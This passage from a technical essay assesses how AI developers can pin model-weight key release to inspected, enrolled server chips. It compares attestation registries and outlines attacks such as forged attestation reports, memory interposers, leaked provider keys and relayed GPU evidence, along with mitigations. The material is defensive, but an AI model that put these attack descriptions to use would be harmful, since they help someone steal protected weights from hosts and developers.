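Matching measurements show that the two pieces of evidence describe the same software, but they don't identify a machine, because every server with that software produces the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the server, and the hash ties the virtual machine to that server. In the simpler version, the customer has to trust the provider to run the hypervisor and the virtual TPM honestly.

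With DCEA, a verifier can check which hypervisor the host started, which an ownership record doesn't show. Flashbots points out that a server with a valid endorsement could still run a modified hypervisor that spies on its virtual machines. Several of the attacks published in 2026 worked this way, but they were on AMD's chips, where DCEA doesn't yet run because SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurement registers it uses. Rezabek and colleagues compared five cloud companies and found that only Google offered what both versions of DCEA need.

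Rezabek and colleagues also give a formal proof that a verifier who accepts both pieces of evidence can conclude that they come from the same machine. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the chip maker's signatures, which is false once a platform key is stolen. Someone with a key from a chip at home could rent a server from the cloud provider, start the approved hypervisor on it, and write the hash of the server's virtual TPM key into a forged TDX report. The measurements would match because the forger would copy them. To catch this, the verifier also has to check the PPID against a list of chips, so DCEA is useful in addition to such a list but does not replace it.

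Sakurai objects for a different reason, that a TPM introduces its own weaknesses. The example is TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that did not need physical access and targeted the signatures of some TPMs.

TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on TDX, roughly a third more than the ordinary check took, and about 5.5 milliseconds on SGX. Signing a machine's certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. Rezabek and colleagues measured about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a physical TPM, 300 for one from a virtual TPM, and about 600 for the whole DCEA exchange. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Sakurai timed only the checking of existing evidence, while the TPM times include producing it.

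Neither overhead matters much for a weight key, because the broker runs the check when a server starts, and loading a large model takes far longer than half a second. The main expense of enrolment is sending people to inspect machines.

### Which schemes were in use

| Scheme | Who vouches | What the verifier checks | Chips | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's server certificates | Apple, after its own inspection | That Apple certified this server | Apple's own | In use; a hardware ledger for Google's servers announced June 2026 |
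| VLEK | AMD, at a cloud provider's request | That the provider's key signed the report | AMD | Available to providers registered with AMD |
| Google's host registry | Google | That the PPID has a record | Intel, on Google's cloud | In use by early 2026 |
| Ownership endorsements (POE) | The owner, or someone signing for it | That the PIID matches a signed endorsement | Intel | Draft standard, July 2026, with working tools |
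| Proof of Cloud registry | An alliance, by majority vote | That the chip identity is in the registry | Intel and AMD | In use by December 2025 |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through TPM certificates | That the TPM and TDX evidence belong together | Intel | Prototype on Google's cloud |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | That the chip identity matches a signed certificate | Intel, AMD, Arm | Prototype, September 2026 |

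Flashbots added Google's registry to its verification software. It would have preferred POE, which any hosting company could adopt, but Google's check was already available. Phala uses part of the DCEA idea in a product, combining an Intel report with one from Google's virtual TPM. Flashbots said in early 2026 that it knew of no timetable for deploying POE. By the time of the July draft, no cloud provider had publicly announced that it was issuing endorsements.

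### What a listing depends on

A registry helps only if someone has properly inspected the machines on it. Users of the Proof of Cloud registry have complained that they can't tell how the alliance checked each machine. One said a participant was surprised to find that a server in his own garage had been listed, apparently because he was a long-standing provider. The story seems to be unconfirmed, but it is the kind of error to expect if members approve operators they know instead of inspecting equipment.

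The alliance's procedure does include physical inspection. Sakurai lists the forms of evidence it accepts: members who witness the machine in person, cryptographic proofs of what a website returned, radio tags that reveal tampering, and DCEA. A witness can open the case, while a proof about a website shows only what the provider published there about the machine, so a broker needs to know which kind of evidence supports an entry. But the example lookup service that the Proof of Cloud Alliance published returns only whether the registry has verified a hardware identity. The same software sends Intel reports to Phala for verification, so a broker that used it would be trusting one member for that part.

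Google's registry and POE rely on the operator's own statements about its machines. Flashbots points out that a thief could steal an endorsed server, or a dishonest operator could let one leave the building, and the server would keep its PIID if it was restarted without a factory reset. It would then continue to pass the check until its endorsement expired or the operator withdrew it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call such evidence a snapshot because it shows that the machine was in the operator's inventory when the entry was signed.

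*Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, notes that cloud operators know where their hardware came from and where they installed it, but customers can see little of this. It proposes that operators reveal a small part of what they know, such as whether they have verified a machine's serial number. This would make a false statement easier to catch later, but customers would still be taking the operator's word for it.

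Rezabek and colleagues reply that a large cloud provider has no good reason to lie, since it would lose more in reputation and future business if caught tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This is convincing when Google or Microsoft hosts an ordinary customer's data, but less so when a small company hosts one very valuable model, or when the host's government wants that model.

A developer in that position could send its own inspector and sign the entries itself rather than accept the host's word. The POE draft separates a machine's owner from the party that signs the endorsement, and TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign. The developer's broker would then have to check who signed an endorsement as well as the owner it names. Intel's tool reports both but leaves the decision to the broker, so a broker that checked only the owner could accept an endorsement that the host had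 signed for itself.

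## What pinning key release to enrolled chips prevents and what it does not

Pinning key release to enrolled chips, which Chuang and colleagues suggested after TEE.fail, stops anyone whose stolen key comes from a chip that isn't enrolled. It does much less against a host that houses the enrolled machines.

The table assumes that the attacker already has the encrypted weights and can reach the broker.

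| What the attacker has | Result with pinning | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A platform key from an unlisted chip | Refused | A false entry in the list |
| A platform key from an enrolled chip in the host's hands | Accepted | Guards, seals or cameras that the host doesn't control |
| A platform key copied before enrolment | Accepted | Renewing the platform's keys at enrolment |
| An enrolled chip that signs a false report | Accepted | A firmware fix that the broker insists on |
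| A leaked provider-wide key | Accepted for any listed chip | A broker that takes only chip-specific certificates |
| A forged CPU report with borrowed GPU evidence | Depends on whose GPU it is | Pinning the GPU, and making it take part in decryption |
| A way to read an enrolled server's memory | Pinning doesn't apply | Different custody, or software that hides the key better |

### Chips outside the list

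A host that extracts a key from a chip bought elsewhere can't change the identity in that chip's certificate, so the broker refuses the request. On AMD machines, this works only if the broker compares the report with the certificate.

Pinning also stops two attacks that don't require a stolen chip key. An attacker could run the approved image on their own genuine server, pass every ordinary check, and read the weight key from memory with an interposer. They could also make their own AMD chip sign a false measurement. Both attacks would work against a broker that accepts any genuine chip.

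The list of enrolled chips then becomes a target, because anyone who can add an entry can make a machine on their own workbench eligible to receive the weight key. The key that signs entries therefore needs as much protection as the weight key. Enrolment is rare enough that a developer can keep the signing key offline and require two people to use it.

### An enrolled chip in the host's hands

Pinning only limits which chips' keys the host can use to forge an accepted report. If the host extracts the key from an enrolled server, the forged report has the right identity and the broker releases the weight key.

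Pinning gives some protection on Intel machines, because the host has to open a server that the developer knows about and may have sealed or put in view of a camera. The seal must protect the whole case, because one altered memory slot is enough for the attack and an inspector would have to check them all. TEE.fail's device monitored a single memory channel on a server with at least eight memory modules, and the researchers changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. A seal doesn't help on AMD's Milan processors, because the host can extract their seed remotely.

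Sakurai's threat model for TEE Anchor assumes that the attacker can't touch the enrolled machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. That is reasonable for a bank enrolling its own servers, but a developer enrolling someone else's servers can't make the same assumption.

### False reports and memory reading

Pinning key release to enrolled chips doesn't stop the AMD routing attacks of 2026, in which an enrolled chip signs a false measurement. Only requiring a minimum firmware version stops them, though the list of enrolled chips shows the developer which servers have outdated firmware.

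Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help against Battering RAM, because firmware can't repair the weakness it exploits. If an enrolled AMD server uses the older DDR4 memory, the host could make it sign false measurements for as long as the server exists.

Pinning also doesn't stop a host from reading the weight key from an enrolled server's memory, whether with an interposer or by other means. Shen and Qin describe BadAML, a 2025 attack that uses the ACPI tables, which firmware supplies to describe a computer's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain code that the operating system runs, and the launch measurement on AMD's machines doesn't cover them. A hostile host can put its own code there and have it run inside the protected virtual machine, while the attestation report still accurately describes the image that started. According to *Physical integrity, attestation,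 and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel's TDX firmware does measure the tables when configured correctly, so a developer can close this route on TDX machines, but not the interposer's route through the memory modules.

### Testing a leaked provider-wide key

A VLEK is a key that AMD certifies for a whole cloud provider. Suppose that chip B is enrolled and someone has stolen the provider's VLEK. The thief writes B's identifier into a forged report, signs it with the VLEK, and attaches the provider's certificate. The broker sees an enrolled chip in the report but can't find the same identifier in the certificate, because a VLEK certificate ties a report to a cloud provider, as Sakurai notes, and not to one chip. A draft standard, *AMD SEV-SNP CoRIM Profile*, likewise identifies the signer by CHIP_ID for a chip's own key and by the provider's name for a VLEK.

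The thief could therefore claim to be B or any other chip on the list. One leaked VLEK would be worse than one leaked chip key, because removing B from the list would not stop the thief from claiming to be another chip on it.

The broker can prevent this by refusing all VLEK certificates. It must identify them from the certificate that verified the signature, not from anything in the report, because the forger wrote the report. The host must then keep using each machine's own key, so a developer should agree on this with the cloud provider before enrolling any chips.

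### Borrowed GPU evidence

Pinning GPUs as well as CPUs would have stopped the relay in TEE.fail, where the GPU was in an unrelated computer.

A host has enrolled GPUs in its own racks, though. It can forge the CPU's report, send the broker's nonce to one of those GPUs, and return the GPU's genuine answer. Recording which GPU belongs with which CPU doesn't prevent this, because the host can use the GPU from the server whose CPU key it copied.

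A real tie between the CPU and GPU would require the GPU to take part in decrypting the weight key. A host that forged a CPU signature would then also have to break the GPU to get anything useful.

### Who should vouch for the machines

By signing an ownership endorsement, a host states that a chip belongs to it. The host can truthfully sign one for a server whose key it has already copied, or for a server on its own workbench. Bronk and colleagues write that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, so the host's endorsement gives no assurance to a developer that distrusts the host.

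The obvious alternative is the developer's own inspector. Other options are an auditor the developer pays or, if the host only rents space, the owner of the building. A server manufacturer could vouch for which processors it shipped, but not for what happened to them later. A group of outside witnesses could also sign, as in the Proof of Cloud registry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that human witnessing was the only one of that registry's three planned levels in operation, and that checking each processor in person doesn't scale. Scaling is a serious problem for a public network, but much less of one for a developer with 50 servers in two buildings.

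A signature records only what the signer saw on the day of signing, and the host could open the case the next morning. A developer could make each entry expire after, say, a month, and have the inspector check the seals before signing again, so that an entry would lapse if its inspection were skipped.

An outside signer can't protect a host from its own government. The same essay discusses national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records may not cover tampering with a server, and the essay's argument that it could is partly speculative. But the concern applies in any country whose government can order a company to act in secret, because a host under such an order couldn't warn the developer.

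### A worked example with assumed numbers

These figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates of real risk. Suppose each enrolled chip has a 0.1% chance of compromise while the model is in service, the chips are independent, and one compromised chip is enough to obtain the weight key. With n enrolled chips, the chance of losing the weights is

P = 1 − 0.999^n

For 50 chips this is about 4.9%, and for 2,000 chips about 86.5%. It passes one half at 693 chips.

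A long list therefore removes much of the benefit of pinning. Protecting each chip better also helps. If the chance per chip were 0.01%, the figure for 2,000 chips would fall to about 18%. A developer may find it easier to keep the list short, for instance by serving its most sensitive model from one small group of servers and its other models from the rest.

The developer could also give each chip only part of the weights. Large models often run across several servers, each of which needs only some of the model's layers. Suppose the developer divides the weights into equal parts with separate keys, and divides the 2,000 chips evenly among the parts.

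| Parts | Chips that can unlock each part | Chance that a given part leaks | Chance that every part leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 500 | 39.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 200 | 18.1% | About 1 in 26 million |

Splitting makes a complete theft much rarer, but the chance that at least one part leaks stays at 86.5% in every row. A partial theft still matters, because someone with most of a model's layers might be able to train replacements for the missing ones.

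The assignment of parts to chips also has to stay fixed. If the broker moves a part to another server whenever one fails, a host with a single compromised chip could keep causing failures until that chip had received every part. Spare servers need the same restriction, because a compromised spare that can stand in for any server could also receive every part.

### When the host colludes

The calculation assumes that chips are compromised independently, but a host that decides to steal the weights can attack every server in its building.

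We can also assume a 1% chance that the host is dishonest and able to extract keys. If one host has all 2,000 chips and the developer has split the weights into ten parts, the chance of a complete theft rises from 1 in 26 million to about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that is the chance that the host is dishonest, and splitting the weights into 20 or 100 parts wouldn't reduce it. With 50 chips and no splitting, the chance of theft rises from 4.9% to 5.8%.

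Spreading complete copies over more hosts raises the chance that at least one is dishonest. That chance is 4.9% for five independent hosts if each has a 1% chance of being dishonest. The engineer at Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that running the same work at several operators makes errors easier to catch, but that every operator holding a secret is another single point of failure.

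Splitting the weights between two hosts helps, because both would have to be dishonest for all the weights to be stolen. On these numbers, the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the hosts are independent, but closer to 1 in 100 if they have the same owner or answer to the same government. The hosts must also exchange intermediate results over a link between two data centres for every word the model generates. The engineer describes a similar drawback for multi-party computation, a way for several computers to work on a secret that none of them holds whole. It adds delay and network traffic, and both grow with distance.

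Independence also fails when one flaw affects every chip of a type. A new software attack on AMD's firmware could make every enrolled AMD server vulnerable on the same day. Keeping complete copies of the weights on both Intel and AMD servers gives an attacker two chances instead of one. If some parts of the weights were only on Intel machines and the rest only on AMD machines, an attacker would need flaws in both to get a complete copy.

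### What the broker can notice

A forger has to use the identity of a machine the developer knows, and that machine is normally running. Its approved software could keep a connection open to the broker, authenticated with the private key it generated at launch. If another report for that machine's chip arrives while the connection is open, either someone has started a second virtual machine on the server or someone else has the chip's key. If the developer allows only one virtual machine per server, the broker can refuse the request and raise an alarm in either case.

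This should catch most outsiders. A thief who copied the key while the server was in a warehouse wouldn't know when the server was due to restart, and would probably connect from an unfamiliar network.

The host is harder to catch, because it can shut the server down before sending the forged request and claim that the extra release was for a restart. A developer could agree on each restart with the host in advance, allow one release for it, and send someone to investigate before allowing a second release.

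Even strict counting of releases would miss a host that used its one permitted release for the forgery, decrypted the weights, and ran the model on the same server without any protection. Customers would still get their answers, and the connection to the broker would work because the host would have the private key that goes with the forged report. Counting detects duplicate releases, and this host would not need one.

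### Striking off one chip

When a developer suspects a chip, it can delete that chip's entry and keep the other servers working. Losing one server out of 2,000 reduces capacity by 0.05%, whereas refusing every chip of a suspect type could shut down the service. Sakurai measured the time to check an organisation's revocation list at under a millisecond.

Revocation by the vendor is slower, even when the vendor has direct evidence that an extracted key is in use. Intel had such evidence because the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that signed fake attestations with a key they had extracted. In a forum notice, Intel told verifiers to fetch a revocation list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. It warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used an old saved list and would keep accepting the fakes. A broker that never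 refreshes its list would also accept them.

Deleting an entry only affects future releases. The removed server still has the weight key in memory until it restarts. The approved software could be written to stop when the broker sends a stop command, but a forger's software would ignore the command.

### Renewing an Intel platform

Elod, who asked on Intel's support forum about recovering from a leaked key, pointed out that someone could steal a key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor. Enrolling that machine would also enroll the thief's copy of the key. Elod asked whether auditing the machine and then locking it up could rule this out. Intel's design allows something close to this because its servers can change their keys.

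*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why servers with several processors don't derive their platform key from secrets in a processor's fuses, as PCs and early single-processor servers did. These servers needed one identity for the whole machine, and Intel didn't want any processor to reveal its fused secrets to the others. The processors therefore generate shared keys at random when the server is first set up. Each processor encrypts a copy under its own hardware key, and the BIOS stores the encrypted copies in flash memory.

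According to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, a factory reset deletes the stored copies of the keys, and the processors generate new random ones. Intel treats the result as a new platform instance, and the server must register again before it can attest. Each processor signs the registration with a key that only its microcode can derive, and Intel's service checks that the processors are genuine and that Intel hasn't revoked any of them. A thief who used an interposer to get the old instance's platform key can't use it to work out the new one.

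According to the same document, Intel derives the PPID from the platform keys, so the new keys created by a reset should change both the PPID and the PIID. A developer can record either one, but has to enrol the server again after a reset.

An inspector should first rewrite the firmware from a known copy, then check the memory slots, reset the platform, register it, record the new identity and seal the case. The firmware comes first because the BIOS stores the encrypted keys and returns them at each start, and the host can modify the BIOS. From Intel's description, it seems that altered firmware could respond to a reset by restoring the keys of another instance that the host had created earlier and already copied. The PIID would change, and the inspector would see nothing wrong.

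A reset doesn't cancel the old identity either. A thief with the old platform key still has Intel's certificate for the old PIID, and an old endorsement matches it until the endorsement expires or its signer's certificate is revoked. That could take years, given the five-year default in Intel's tool. Bronk and colleagues say that a reset "naturally orphans" endorsements of the old PIID, and the Ritual engineer's essay likewise treats them as invalid afterwards, but this is true only for the honest server, which no longer matches them. The developer has to delete the old entry and, if it suspects theft, ask Intel to revoke the old certificate.

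Microcode updates that raise the security version also replace the key but keep the enrolled identity. However, Intel says it generally limits these recoveries to two a year.

Renewal protects against whoever had the machine before, but not against a host that fits an interposer afterwards.

Intel may also have a copy of the platform keys. In direct registration, its service stores them in encrypted form. In indirect registration, it uses them only long enough to issue the certificate. The certificate records which method was used, and the choice is permanent for that platform instance. Pinning alone wouldn't stop someone who got an enrolled server's key from Intel, whether by theft or by court order. A developer worried about this can require indirect registration and check the certificate, which takes little effort.

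### Retiring an AMD chip

AMD's chips have no equivalent of the factory reset. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AMD's design offers no way to limit the lifetime of its signing keys. The chip's identifier is as permanent as its seed, so the developer can't give the chip a new identifier and leave a thief with the old one.

Raising the minimum firmware version can deal with a leaked secret for one version. If the thief has the seed, the developer has to permanently remove the chip from the enrollment list and have the processor replaced.

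Inspecting an AMD chip before enrolment can't show that its seed is safe, though it might reveal one kind of theft on Milan. One of Shen and Qin's two methods permanently alters the seed in the fuses while recovering its original value, so the chip then derives a different key from the one AMD certified. If an inspector restored AMD's firmware and requested a report, the signature should fail verification. Voltage glitching leaves no such trace, so a chip that passes inspection could still have had its seed stolen. For AMD servers, the developer would do better to buy new processors through its own supplier and keep them from the host until its own staff install them.

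### Weight keys already released

Every measure here works before or during a key release. Once a host has decrypted the weights, changes to the developer's list, certificates or broker have no effect on that copy. Re-encrypting the stored files under a new key protects only against someone who has the old weight key but hasn't yet copied the old files. An outsider might be in that position, but a host almost never is.

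Removing the chip from the enrolled list keeps later models from the thief, as long as the developer knows to remove it. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because developers often make a new version by training an existing model further, and a thief who has the earlier version already has most of the work that went into the new one.
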